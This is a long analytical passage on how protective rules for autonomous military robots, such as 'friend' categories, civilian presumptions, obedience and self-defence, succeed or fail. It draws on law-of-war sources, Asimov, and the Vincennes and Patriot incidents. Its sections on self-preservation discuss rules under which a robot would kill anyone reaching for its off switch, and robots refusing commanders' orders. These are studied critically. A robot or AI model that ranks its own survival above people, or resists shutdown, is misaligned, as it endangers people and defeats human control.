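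The scheme leaves out civilians because it has only two categories, and more careful writers than Randall have made the same mistake. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) wanted robots able to "kill the right humans and not the wrong (friendly) ones". Elsewhere they take civilians very seriously, and they expect serious moral objections to any robot that causes more collateral damage than human soldiers would. The sentence is probably loosely worded, but a programmer who worked from it alone would write no rule about civilians.

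A rule that protects humans requires the robot to recognise harm as well as people. Lin and colleagues give the example of a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded fighter. A robot following Asimov's first law might rush to stop the operation.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The last row probably matters most in practice, since soldiers often cannot tell who somebody is. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52(3) has a similar rule for objects such as houses and schools.

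Suppose a drone's camera detects a man of about 25 on a road near the front, with no visible weapon and no transmitter. The treaty presumes that he is a civilian unless information indicates otherwise. A rule based on "friend" status treats him as not a friend unless he carries a transmitter, and nobody has given him one.

The treaty came into force in December 1978 (ICRC, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 2010). By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. All four are among the nine governments that Randall's 2016 article listed as having armed drones. Customary international law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty, still binds states outside the treaty. For the United States, the dispute is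 therefore whether customary law also contains the presumption.

From 2015 the US Department of Defense held that there was no legal presumption that a person is a civilian. The 2016 edition of its Law of War Manual rejected both that presumption and any rule that would stop commanders from acting on the information they had in doubtful cases. The department argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, and that it might encourage fighters to hide among civilians, endangering more of them. Several legal scholars called this position an error.

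In July 2023, the US Department of Defense reversed its position and revised its Law of War Manual to say that commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's General Counsel, described this as a legal duty in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). She noted that the manual gives the department's views, not necessarily those of the whole US government.

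In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Michael Meier, an Army adviser on the law of war, welcomes the change. He quotes an example from the manual that fits the man on the road. Without further information, being a male of military age is not enough to make somebody a target. Meier thinks the revision matches what US forces already did, and an Army field manual already told soldiers and marines to treat doubtful cases as civilians. He adds that no serious commentator reads customary law as protecting a person whenever there is any doubt. The presumption is a starting point for a good-faith judgement, and the manual sets no percentage of certainty for overturning it.

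Others were more critical of the change. A reply in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, subtitled "The Civilian Presumption Misnomer", questions its legal basis and its wisdom. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, regards the revisions as significant but confusing to implement.

If Meier is right about existing practice, the revision changed little for human commanders. It would matter more for a robot, because someone has to set a starting value for everyone it detects and specify how much evidence is enough to change it. How well the presumption protects people then depends on the robot's error rates.

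Whose safety counts also depends on the people who check targets. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams meant to limit harm to civilians. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the civilian-protection programme could be partly restored.

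### Definitions that nobody sees

A rule that uses the word "friend" openly leaves people out. A designer can exclude people less visibly by keeping the word "human" and changing the robot's definition of it. Clarke points out that a robot's description of a human being could depend on skin colour, height or accent. In one of Asimov's novels, robots realise that the first law might be "whatever those who design robots define them to be". They foresee "measureless destruction" if different robots have different narrow definitions, and decide to count every member of the species *Homo sapiens* as human.

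A vision system could learn a narrow definition of "human" by accident. If its training pictures contained very few people lying down, it might fail to recognise a wounded man on the ground as human. An inspector can't find this gap by reading the robot's rules, and so has to test the robot on many kinds of people to learn whom it protects.

### Owners and authorised personnel

Some rules for commercial robots could use a still narrower term, "owner". In *A Robotic Bill of Rights*, the security writer Schneier passes on Greg London's proposed amendments to Asimov's laws. The first requires a robot to act in its owner's best interests, and the second forbids it to hide from its owner that it has carried out an order. These look fairly harmless because the ban on harming humans still overrides them, and they could be useful for a household robot that might otherwise serve its manufacturer.

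Replacing "human" with "owner" in the first law would leave all five people in the table unprotected, including the friendly soldier standing next to the robot. The owner of a military robot is normally a state, so the robot could leave that soldier behind to save an expensive radar. If the software treats whoever holds the robot as its owner, a captured robot would also start protecting the enemy.

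A milder kind of partiality ranks people without excluding anyone. Clarke quotes one of Asimov's robots telling the person it serves that it "must guard" that person's safety if it conflicts with somebody else's. The robot still protects the other person when there is no conflict, which is far more than Randall's rule does for a non-friend. Asimov was inconsistent about this. Elsewhere his robots are not allowed to judge who deserves to live, and in a later story they "go by numbers" because judging people's worth would take too long, so they would save two strangers rather than the one person the first robot would guard.

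In *It's The Law*, the science fiction writer David Langford parodies robot laws by openly restricting whose safety and whose orders count. His first law protects "authorised Government personnel" and requires the robot to "terminate intruders with extreme prejudice". The second requires it to obey authorised personnel unless their orders conflict with the third, which has the robot guard its own existence with lethal weapons because it is "bloody expensive".

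Langford's first law narrows the protected group and also obliges the robot to kill intruders. An intruder is anyone in the wrong place without permission, whether or not they are dangerous. That includes a child who climbs the fence to fetch a ball and perhaps a clerk whose pass expired yesterday. For the five people in the table, "authorised personnel" gives much the same results as "friend", except that even a friendly soldier needs the right pass. Someone walking past outside the fence is neither authorised nor an intruder, so the first law neither protects him nor requires the robot to kill him, but under the third law he could be in danger if he touched the robot.

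### How far soldiers may put comrades first

There are reasons to doubt that a military robot should treat everyone alike. Soldiers depend on one another for their lives, and most people think soldiers owe their comrades protection that they don't owe strangers. A state also sends its soldiers into danger, which plausibly gives it a duty not to waste their lives.

The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues that states' duty to protect their soldiers obliges them to deploy sophisticated autonomous weapons. On this argument, a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal, psychological or moral risk, so it ought to use any technology that reduces those risks and is as effective as the alternatives. The post contends that sophisticated autonomous weapons would meet both conditions and that no other feasible option would.

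The argument depends on what "unnecessary" means. Suppose there is a family in the cellar of a building that soldiers could either clear room by room or have shelled from a distance. Clearing it is riskier for the soldiers but spares the family. Whether the extra risk is unnecessary depends on whether sparing the family was part of the job, which a duty to one's own soldiers does not determine. Without a separate duty to civilians, the soldiers' safety would justify shelling every building.

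Lin and colleagues offer one reason for such a duty, which is that civilians do not choose the risks they bear. They reject leaving it to soldiers in the field to judge which risks are acceptable, partly for this reason. The contrast with soldiers is not perfect, as they acknowledge, because soldiers generally cannot refuse a dangerous task either. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army malfunctioned and killed nine soldiers on its own side. (A "friend" rule would have been no help there, since a malfunctioning gun isn't applying any rule.)

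Concern for one's own side can easily end a duty to outsiders. In 1942 the German navy's Laconia Order released submarines from the long-standing obligation to rescue survivors at sea. Submarines had little room for survivors, and on the surface they were exposed to radar and attack. Other navies soon did the same.

Partiality can be given a number, and then it looks much less extreme than "friend". Imagine a robot at a checkpoint with soldiers behind it and a car approaching too fast. If the robot waits three more seconds for a clear view, the chance that a soldier dies rises by 1 percentage point, and the chance that the robot kills an innocent driver falls by 20 points. Let *w* be the number of strangers' lives that the army counts as equal to one soldier's life. Waiting is better if

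0.20 > *w* × 0.01,

which holds whenever *w* is below 20. An army that valued each of its soldiers as highly as ten strangers would still have its robot wait. Under "friend" the robot fires, because the driver's life counts for nothing and the 1-point risk settles the matter.

These figures are invented, and the answer could be the opposite for a different car. A high *w* also does not make the shot lawful. If only the car's speed suggests that the driver is a fighter, the presumption of civilian status may forbid aiming at him, however highly the army values its own soldiers.

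Robots weaken the case for partiality in one respect. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits before firing risks his own life. If only a machine is within range, waiting risks a piece of equipment, so loyalty to comrades gives no reason to shoot early. The reasons for the Laconia Order would also lose most of their force for an uncrewed rescue boat.

### Who may give orders

Asimov's second law requires robots to obey "human beings", and in one of his stories robots must decide whether that includes a child, a criminal or a decent man who doesn't understand what his order will cause. They settle on obeying humans who are "fit by mind, character, and knowledge". One of them then decides that its fellow robot is a human, and fitter than the others. A test of merit therefore lets the robot pick its own commander. Armies decide who gives orders by rank and appointment, which are much easier to check.

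In 2009 the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed replacing all three of Asimov's laws. Their second law requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles, instead of obeying everyone. The robot might ignore a hacker completely. If someone with a legitimate role gives an order beyond his authority, the robot can ask him to have a superior confirm it. For a military robot this is clearly better than "obey human beings", and better than "obey authorised personnel" too, because authorised people differ in what they may order. A supply sergeant, for example, may send the robot for water but may not order it to open fire.

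Their first law applies to people, who may not deploy a robot unless they and the machine, as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They argue that a robot is legally a product, so after an accident investigators look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to supervise it. They also want robots to carry recorders, like an aircraft's black box, so that investigators can trace what happened.

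Murphy and Woods name no protected group, which avoids the trouble with "friend". Under their rule, the law of war determines whom a military robot must protect, including civilians and surrendering fighters. The rule might have stopped an army from deploying a badly tested gun, but it gives the machine nothing to check at the moment of firing, so it cannot stop a deployed gun from shooting the wrong person.

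A robot that obeys only certain people must be able to recognise them. A valid code on a radio link shows that the sender has the key, but he may have taken both radio and key from a dead operator. Randall expected enemies to "hack, corrupt or recruit" robots. Lin and colleagues worry that a captured robot could be reprogrammed to bypass the code.

Clarke notes that Asimov's robots can be ordered to wait until somebody calls them, so an intruder could disable a robot guard by ordering it to wait.

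### Unlawful orders

A genuine order from the right officer can still be unlawful. In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Hegseth declared "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". "No quarter" means killing fighters who surrender, and the Hague Convention of 1907 forbids even declaring it. *‘No Quarter’ Declaration by Pete Hegseth ‘Constitutes a War Crime’*, in the Alaska Native News, quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy officer, as saying such an order would be illegal. Daniel Maurer, a former Army lawyer, warned that subordinates who carried it out could be prosecuted.

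Hegseth made the remark at a press conference, and it is not evidence that any unit received such an order. If a commander did order a unit to shoot prisoners, soldiers would have a personal reason to refuse, because they could go to prison for obeying. A robot has no such reason, so whether it refuses depends entirely on its rules. It refuses if protecting humans or following the law of war ranks above obedience. It shoots the prisoners if the rule ranked above obedience protects only friends, or if obedience ranks first, whether the lower rule protects all humans or only friends.

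Lin and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a commander orders a robot to attack a house known to shelter insurgents. The robot's sensors see through the walls and detect many children inside. Its rules of engagement require it to minimise civilian casualties, so it refuses. They ask whether the army should defer to the robot, which may have better information, or to the commander, whose order is legitimate as far as he knows. They also ask who would be responsible for the consequences of a refusal, and whether robots that can refuse would lead human soldiers to refuse more often.

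The robot can resolve part of this dilemma by reporting what it sees. Clarke notes that Asimov's second law would generally let a robot ask for clarification. The robot could hold its fire, send the officer the image and ask him to confirm. If he had not known about the children, he can cancel the attack. If he confirms, he takes responsibility for an informed decision. The dilemma remains if he confirms a plainly excessive attack or if the radio link is down. A "friend" robot would have no reason to mention the children, because they are not friends, so it would never ask.

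Lin and colleagues discuss obedience in general as "slave morality", meaning that a robot may choose how to reach its goals but not the goals themselves, and that one of those goals is always to obey its commander. They argue that if ethics is only a matter of following rules, such a robot's ethics reduces to its commander's. They treat this as a reason against giving military robots a purely rule-based ethics.

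Yet in passages that Porcino quotes in *The New Laws of Robotics*, they recommend slave morality for the foreseeable future. They argue that a robot that could set its own goals would be extremely dangerous and would shift moral responsibility from the commanding officer to the machine. They conclude that requiring slave morality solves both problems.

"Slave morality" solves less than Lin and colleagues suggest, because they also want the law of war and the rules of engagement programmed in and "steadfastly obeyed". If a commander orders a robot to kill prisoners, the order conflicts with the law, and slave morality doesn't determine which the robot should obey. If the law ranks higher, the robot refuses the order without choosing any goal of its own, much as Asimov's robots do, so refusal doesn't require the free will that worries Lin and colleagues. Porcino's more practical objection is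 that rule sets like these assume that developers can prove that no combination of inputs will break a rule, and that nobody will tamper with the program afterwards.

The peace activist David Swanson doubts that armed forces want robots that refuse orders. In *The Three Laws of Pentagon Robotics*, he argues that robots appeal to the Pentagon because they carry out orders that a moral being would disobey. His satirical first law requires a robot to "kill and injure human beings as ordered". The second requires it to obey all orders except those that "result from human weakness" and conflict with the mission to kill. The third requires it to protect itself, as far as the first two allow.

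Swanson's satire reverses Asimov's exception clause, so that a robot may refuse an order to spare someone rather than an order to harm someone. He also claims that human soldiers already follow the same laws, which ignores that courts can punish soldiers for obeying illegal orders. Still, his second law is uncomfortably close to Randall's serious proposal, under which a robot ignores a ceasefire while a sniper threatens its squad.

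A designer could avoid that result by treating orders to fire and orders to stop differently. The robot would fire only after checking that the order is genuine, that the sender has authority to give it and that the target is lawful, but it would stop at once for anyone on its own side. This design has the weakness Clarke found in the robot guard, because making a robot easier to stop also makes it easier for an enemy with a stolen radio to switch it off. Stop orders therefore need some authentication too, but every check delays a ceasefire.

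## When a robot may use force to protect itself

A soldier may shoot back at somebody who is trying to kill him, but a robot's right to do the same is much less clear, because destroying an unoccupied machine kills nobody. Designers have ranked a robot's survival last among its rules, first, and in between. The ranking matters most when the robot cannot tell whether an approaching person means harm.

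### Self-preservation last, and first

Asimov ranked self-preservation last, so his robots may not defend themselves by hurting people. They can still run away, hide or hold a door shut. Clarke notes that a robot would need enough speed and dexterity to fend people off without injuring them. A sentry robot armed with a machine gun is not equipped to push people aside gently, so its best option is usually to leave.

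Mark Tilden, a robot builder at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put self-preservation first. Tilden (1993), in *The Evolution of Functional Robo-Ecologies*, gives three laws: a robot must "protect its existence at all costs", obtain and keep access to a power source, and continually look for better power sources. Other orderings that put self-preservation first still include lower-priority rules about harm and orders, but Tilden's laws mention neither humans nor orders.

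A robot that followed these laws literally would kill anyone who reached for its off switch, if it could. Tilden had built nearly forty robots, none of which could do this. Most were solar-powered and smaller than a telephone, and had no processor. They included a window cleaner, some floor cleaners and a cat toy. He wanted machines that could survive in messy surroundings without supervision, and some had run continually for over three years. He thought Asimov's laws made good fiction but "lousy robots". In his text, he mentions defence only in a list of possible later applications, along with medicine and space.

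Treating Tilden's laws as a proposal for weapons would be unfair. A cat toy can protect itself "at all costs" by getting away from the cat, but the same rule would permit an armed sentry to shoot anyone who might damage it.

A later version of Tilden's first law omits "at all costs." *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists the "survival laws" that Tilden and Brosl Hasslacher devised at Los Alamos in 1994–95, and the first requires only that a machine protect its existence. The omission changes less than it seems to, since a rule with strict priority already applies at all costs. The rule is an awkward fit for the mine-clearing robots that Tilden also worked on at Los Alamos, because such a robot is safest outside the minefield.

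### Ducking and handing over control

Under Murphy and Woods's third replacement law, a robot should have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can pass control smoothly to others and the first two laws still hold. Those laws concern safe deployment and people's roles.

Murphy and Woods complained that real robots protected themselves too little. A military or bomb-disposal robot typically relied on a remote operator for its safety. The operator worked through a poor interface with a time delay, and might be tired or overloaded. They compared this to an astronaut having to ask mission control for permission to duck. Engineers had known of a partial remedy, guarded motion, since the 1960s. A person drives, but the software blocks a dangerous move, such as hitting an obstacle, unless the driver explicitly orders it. Murphy and Woods suspected that manufacturers left it out because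 the extra sensors cost money and customers underestimated how often things go wrong.

These are all ways to move a robot out of danger, and none requires a weapon. The third law does not expressly forbid a robot to shoot in self-defence, but anyone who deployed one that did would still have to meet the first law's legal and professional standards, which for an army include the law of war.

The condition about control is useful at a gate or a checkpoint. If a car approaches too fast, the robot can reverse behind a barrier, sound an alarm, and give a soldier the camera feed and control of the gun. But if the car is three seconds away and the soldier needs ten seconds to understand what he sees, he cannot take over smoothly, and the robot should have called him earlier. Murphy and Woods therefore want designers to work out in advance which situations require a transfer of control. Their law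 leaves it unclear whether the robot should act alone or accept the damage in an attack that nobody foresaw.

### Arkin's case against self-defence as an excuse

Soldiers who kill civilians often explain that they thought they were in danger. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that a robot should never have this excuse. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan write in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that robots "can and should value civilian lives above their own continued existence". They concede that nobody can guarantee armies will build robots this way, but argue that an ethical robot must have this priority.

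Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* presents this as one reason to expect that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot does not need to shoot before it is sure of its target. It can hold its fire and accept the risk, and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary.

Arkin's position still allows the robot to shoot an enemy fighter who attacks it, because the fighter is a lawful target whether or not he is attacking. The robot may kill civilians as collateral damage during a mission, within the limits of proportionality, but danger to the robot cannot justify those deaths. The robot may also defend human soldiers who are under attack.

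However, a commander could get around the rule by declaring that the mission depends on keeping the robot in working order. Civilians killed to protect the robot would then count as collateral damage of the mission, which would in effect bring back self-preservation as a reason for using force. To prevent this, someone has to limit how much the robot's survival can count as military advantage.

### A car approaches a checkpoint

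The difference between protecting a machine and protecting soldiers can be large, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. A car is approaching a robot at a checkpoint. The driver may be an attacker, or he may have failed to see the sign. Let

- *p* be the chance that this is an attack;
- *L* be the loss if an attack succeeds;
- *C* be the harm of killing an innocent driver.

For simplicity, assume that firing always stops the car, that the robot can only fire or hold its fire, and that an attacker's death counts for nothing. Holding fire then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The robot should fire only if

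*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

The table sets both *C* and the value of a soldier's life at 100. The robot is worth 1, which matters only when it stands alone.

| What an attack would cost | *L* | Fire only if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| The robot alone | 1 | 99% |
| Soldiers beside it, one expected death | 100 | 50% |
| Soldiers beside it, ten expected deaths | 1,000 | 9% |
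| The robot, with self-preservation in strict first place | no trade-off allowed | 0% |

A robot guarding only itself should almost never fire. If it gives its own survival strict priority, it will fire on every car it cannot avoid, because every real car has some chance of destroying it.

The 9% row is troubling for a different reason, which is that among cars right at that threshold, the robot kills ten innocent drivers for every attacker it stops. The threshold is set this low because each attacker would have killed ten soldiers, but the law of war probably would not allow it, since a one-in-eleven chance that a man is a fighter is a very weak reason to set aside the presumption that he is a civilian.

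The threshold also rises with the number of people in the car. If the car might hold a family of four, *C* is 400, and a robot beside soldiers, with one death expected among them, should fire only above 80%.

Warnings can change *p*, but only if people notice them. Suppose the chance of attack starts at 20%, and the robot turns on a siren and a flashing light. If 90% of innocent drivers would stop and no attacker would, a car that keeps coming has a 71% chance of being an attack:

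0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71.

A 71% chance of attack is enough to fire in defence of soldiers, where the threshold is 50%, but far too low to fire in defence of the robot. Now suppose that low sun hides the warning light and the driver's radio drowns out the siren, so that only 20% of innocent drivers would stop. The chance that a car that keeps coming is attacking is then about 24%, but a robot defending soldiers that still assumes its warnings work will calculate 71% and fire.

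### The case for letting it shoot back

Valuing the robot at 1 favors Arkin's side of the argument, because a robot's price may be the least important part of its loss. Suppose a sentry robot stands outside a building where soldiers are asleep. If attackers destroy it, there is a 20% chance that they go on to kill one of the soldiers. *L* is then 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21, and the threshold falls from 99% to 83%. That is still a demanding standard, but an army that counted only the robot's purchase price would be ignoring the risk to its soldiers.

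Capture is a separate problem because attackers who take a robot intact may get its weapons, codes and sensors. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute on uncrewed vessels mentions missing camera equipment and predicts that adversaries will keep seizing such craft. It proposes giving the vessels a clearer legal status rather than arming them to resist boarders.

There is some evidence that uncrewed machines attract attacks. Iranian jets fired at an American Predator drone in 2012 and missed. In December 2016, China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it after diplomatic protests. In June 2019, Iran fired a missile at a Reaper drone and missed. Later that month, it shot down a Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $176 million. The United States made no immediate armed response to any of these incidents.

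These incidents can also support the opposite conclusion. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* finds that decision-makers regard drones as less escalatory than platforms that put operators at risk. If the Reaper had automatically destroyed the missile launcher, it would probably have killed Iranians to save an uncrewed aircraft, and the two governments would then have been arguing over deaths as well as a missile that missed.

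An army can also protect a robot's secrets without shooting anyone. The robot can erase its codes, disable its gun or drive away. Some of these measures conflict with a self-preservation rule, since a robot that ranks its own survival first would not wreck itself to keep the enemy from getting its weapon.

### What US rules say about uncrewed machines

US forces have standing rules of engagement, which commanders can supplement for a particular mission. The Department of Defense (2023) released a partly redacted copy of the 2005 edition under the Freedom of Information Act. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) still described that edition as current.

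Under these rules, unit commanders always have an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or designated persons or property. It also includes force that directly impedes the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. Forces should give a warning when time and circumstances permit. They may use more force than the attacker does, but no more than the situation requires. They may also defend other US forces nearby.

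A robot standing beside soldiers could presumably fire under that last provision, subject to any other policy governing the weapon. The general self-defence rules do not specify whether a robot alone is a unit, part of a unit or equipment. The released air rules mention uncrewed aircraft, but as possible targets. Under those rules, US forces should consider whether an object in the air is an aircraft or an unmanned aerial vehicle before firing at it, presumably because shooting down an unmanned vehicle kills nobody on board.

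In *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, Herb Lin (2016) considered an anti-aircraft battery that points its fire-control radar at a US aircraft. If the aircraft is crewed, the pilot may have the right to destroy the radar with a missile. Lin asked whether a drone's operator has the same right. He did not answer the question, but he expected the answer to depend on circumstances and thought the military would have to interpret or rewrite its rules as drones spread.

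The answer depends partly on what unit self-defence is. Opinio Juris' *Unit Self-Defence* (2014) sets out three readings, and they give different results for an empty drone:

- A state may be delegating a limited part of its national right of self-defence to its commanders. Force is then easier to justify if destroying the drone counts as an armed attack on the state. *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* doubts that every unlawful use of force reaches that level, and notes that necessity and proportionality would limit the response even if it did.
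- Unit self-defence may be a reminder of the ordinary criminal-law right to protect oneself and other people. On this reading, an operator sitting safely in another country has nobody to defend.
- It may simply be an order to use force when certain conditions hold. The order can then cover robots if whoever wrote it wanted it to, though it still has to comply with the law.

If a lone robot counts as a unit, its commander is obliged to defend it, which is hard to reconcile with Arkin's view that the robot should sacrifice itself when civilians are at risk. If it counts as equipment, the commander can accept its loss. The standing rules allow commanders to limit individual self-defence by soldiers in their units, so it would be odd if commanders could not also order a robot to hold its fire.

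The rules do cover some property with no people in it. A commander who controls a satellite may move it, turn it or switch it off to protect it. If countering a hostile act in space takes force, the preferred effects are local, reversible and temporary. Wreckage and other US government property at sea get stronger protection. US forces should first radio a foreign ship that is after the same object and ask it to keep its distance. But if foreign forces forcibly disrupt the recovery of specified property, that is a hostile act, and US forces will counter it with proportionate measures. The rules therefore do not rule out using force to protect an unoccupied object. In a recovery at sea, though, a commander on the scene makes the decision, and American sailors are usually there too.

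Copying these definitions into a robot would be risky. A farmer who shoves a patrol robot out of his field is using force that directly impedes its mission, so a program that applied the definitions literally could classify this as a hostile act. A sensible officer would move the robot. For land forces, the released rules list warnings, a show of force, riot control agents (with authorisation) and non-lethal weapons among the possible responses, but a robot equipped only with a machine gun can use few of these.

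Self-defence has been interpreted broadly even for human units. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense*, Colonel Gary Corn criticises the standing rules for blurring self-defence with offensive targeting. Gaston (2019), in *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield*, discusses strikes that US forces described as self-defence, although they were made to help partner forces and no Americans were at direct risk. Arkin's permission to defend fellow soldiers could be interpreted just as broadly unless the programmer specifies who counts as a fellow soldier and how close the danger must be.

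### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The US military's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending and had sent a military code. The inquiry attributed these errors largely to stress and to an expectation of attack that distorted how the crew read the data. The system's display also made it easier to misjudge altitude changes, because operators had to compare successive figures to see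 whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

The rule allowed the captain of the *Vincennes* to fire on hostile intent, without waiting for the aircraft to attack. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, the Navy had stressed that captains should not wait for the first hit. The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes to decide. His ship sent repeated warnings and got no reply, but many of them went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. As at the checkpoint with the drowned-out siren, silence was much weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed.

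The checkpoint formula gives a rough idea of how sure the captain needed to be. If an attack would have killed 37 sailors, as the one on the *Stark* did, and a mistake would kill 290 people, the threshold is 290 / (37 + 290), or about 89%. But even a strict threshold might not have saved the airliner, because a firing rule depends on the classification it is given. The captain was hearing that a fighter was diving towards him, so his estimate of *p* may well have been above 89%.

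Arkin cites the shootdown as an example of "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. He argues that robots need not have this weakness. The recorded data support his argument, since a program that read the altitude would have detected that the aircraft was climbing. But software can fail in a different way, by applying a bad category consistently.

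### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The RAF's board of inquiry, whose findings the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the battery itself appeared to be the target.

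This time the first error was in the machine's classification. Its criteria for recognising such missiles covered many types from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq actually had. The battery's equipment also interrogated the aircraft's identification system and got no reply, probably because that system had failed.

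The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. They also lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them because some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

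The crew followed their self-defence rules, which allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile. The board criticised those rules as not robust enough to prevent the battery from misclassifying a friendly aircraft and firing on it in self-defence. Requiring a person to decide whether to launch had added little protection, because that person had a minute to decide, saw the target labelled as a missile on the screen and had been instructed to trust the label.

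A robot defending the sailors on the *Vincennes* or the soldiers at the Patriot battery could still have fired under Arkin's exception for comrades, despite his ban on self-defence as an excuse. An uncrewed *Vincennes* could have let the aircraft come closer, risking a very expensive ship but no crew. An uncrewed Patriot battery would be a harder case, because troops elsewhere depend on its radar to stop incoming missiles. Even so, nobody at the battery would have died if it had waited a few more seconds, and by then the Tornado might no longer have looked like a missile.

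## How exceptions weaken a rule that protects people

Imagine a patrol robot whose protective rule has two exceptions: "do not harm civilians unless they commit a hostile act or enter a closed zone". If E1 stands for the hostile act and E2 for entering the zone, the rule protects a civilian only when

not E1 and not E2,

which means that both conditions have to be false. A third exception would add a third condition that has to be false. It might never apply to anybody, and then it does no damage, but it can't protect anyone whom the rule left exposed before. Each exception added with "or" therefore shrinks the protection or leaves it as it was.

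Each condition added to an exception with "and" makes the exception narrower. Under "unless they commit a hostile act and are inside a closed zone", the robot may fire only when both conditions are true. An exception to an exception also gives protection back, as in "unless they enter a closed zone, except to collect the wounded".

When the ban on harm is switched off, the robot follows the lower-ranked rules, which do not in themselves require it to shoot. A robot with Asimov's ranking that finds a man in the closed zone will then leave him alone unless an order or its own survival gives it a reason to hurt him. Any valid order is reason enough, and so is a slight risk to the robot.

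Civilians can lose their protection under such a rule in four ways that its author may not have intended:

- The robot misdetects the condition. A farmer lifts a hoe, and the software classifies it as a rifle.
- The wording is vague. A teenager who describes passing trucks to a friend by phone may or may not be committing a hostile act, and two programmers could write opposite tests for it.
- The party that the rule restrains decides whether the condition holds. If a farmer shoves the robot out of his field, the unit that wants him gone also judges whether the shove was hostile.
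- Somebody brings the condition about on purpose. An officer redraws the closed zone at night, and a family wakes up inside it.

Better sensors help only with misdetection. A perfect camera would be no use to the family, who really are inside the zone.

### What a 2% error rate does

The numbers here are illustrative. A robot at a checkpoint meets 1,000 people, of whom 10 are attackers. It may not harm anyone unless the person commits a hostile act. Its detector catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 2% of everybody else, so the exception permits fire on

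0.95 × 10 = 9.5 attackers and 0.02 × 990 = 19.8 others.

The rule should have protected about two thirds of the people exposed (19.8 out of 29.3). The detector classifies 98% of harmless people correctly, but harmless people outnumber attackers 99 to 1.

The share of harmless people among those exposed to fire depends heavily on where the robot stands. If the same robot defends a trench against an assault, and 500 of the 1,000 people it meets are attackers, the exception permits fire on 475 attackers and 10 others, so about 2% of those exposed are harmless. Testing the detector in the trench would give an army a very misleading idea of its performance at the checkpoint. To reduce the harmless share at the checkpoint to a tenth, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

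Now add a second exception, "or carries a weapon", whose detector also flags 2% of harmless people, independently of the first. The number of harmless people exposed rises to

990 × (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 39.

Five such exceptions expose about 95 harmless people, and ten expose about 181. The first detector missed only half an attacker on average, so a second exception can expose at most half an attacker more, while also exposing about 19 more harmless people.

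Joining the same two conditions with "and" reduces the number of harmless people the rule exposes to about 0.4. It also exposes about 9 attackers if the second detector, like the first, catches 95% of them. Both figures generously assume that the detectors make errors independently. If both use one camera and mistake the same hoes for rifles, the rule exposes the same 19.8 harmless people whether the conditions are joined with "and" or "or".

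People who live near a checkpoint also pass it more than once. A baker who crosses every day for 30 days, with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 45% chance of at least one. Real errors would probably cluster, with most people never triggering the detector and a few, such as a man with a metal crutch, triggering it every morning.

The exception would permit firing but not require it, so a soldier could check each alarm first. But two in three alarms would be false, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to check one.

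### "Little Lost Robot"

In this story, the engineers delete the robots' duty to rescue people, which works like adding an exception to the first law for harm through inaction. They had a sensible reason, since radiation that people could safely stand for a while destroyed the robots that went in to fetch them.

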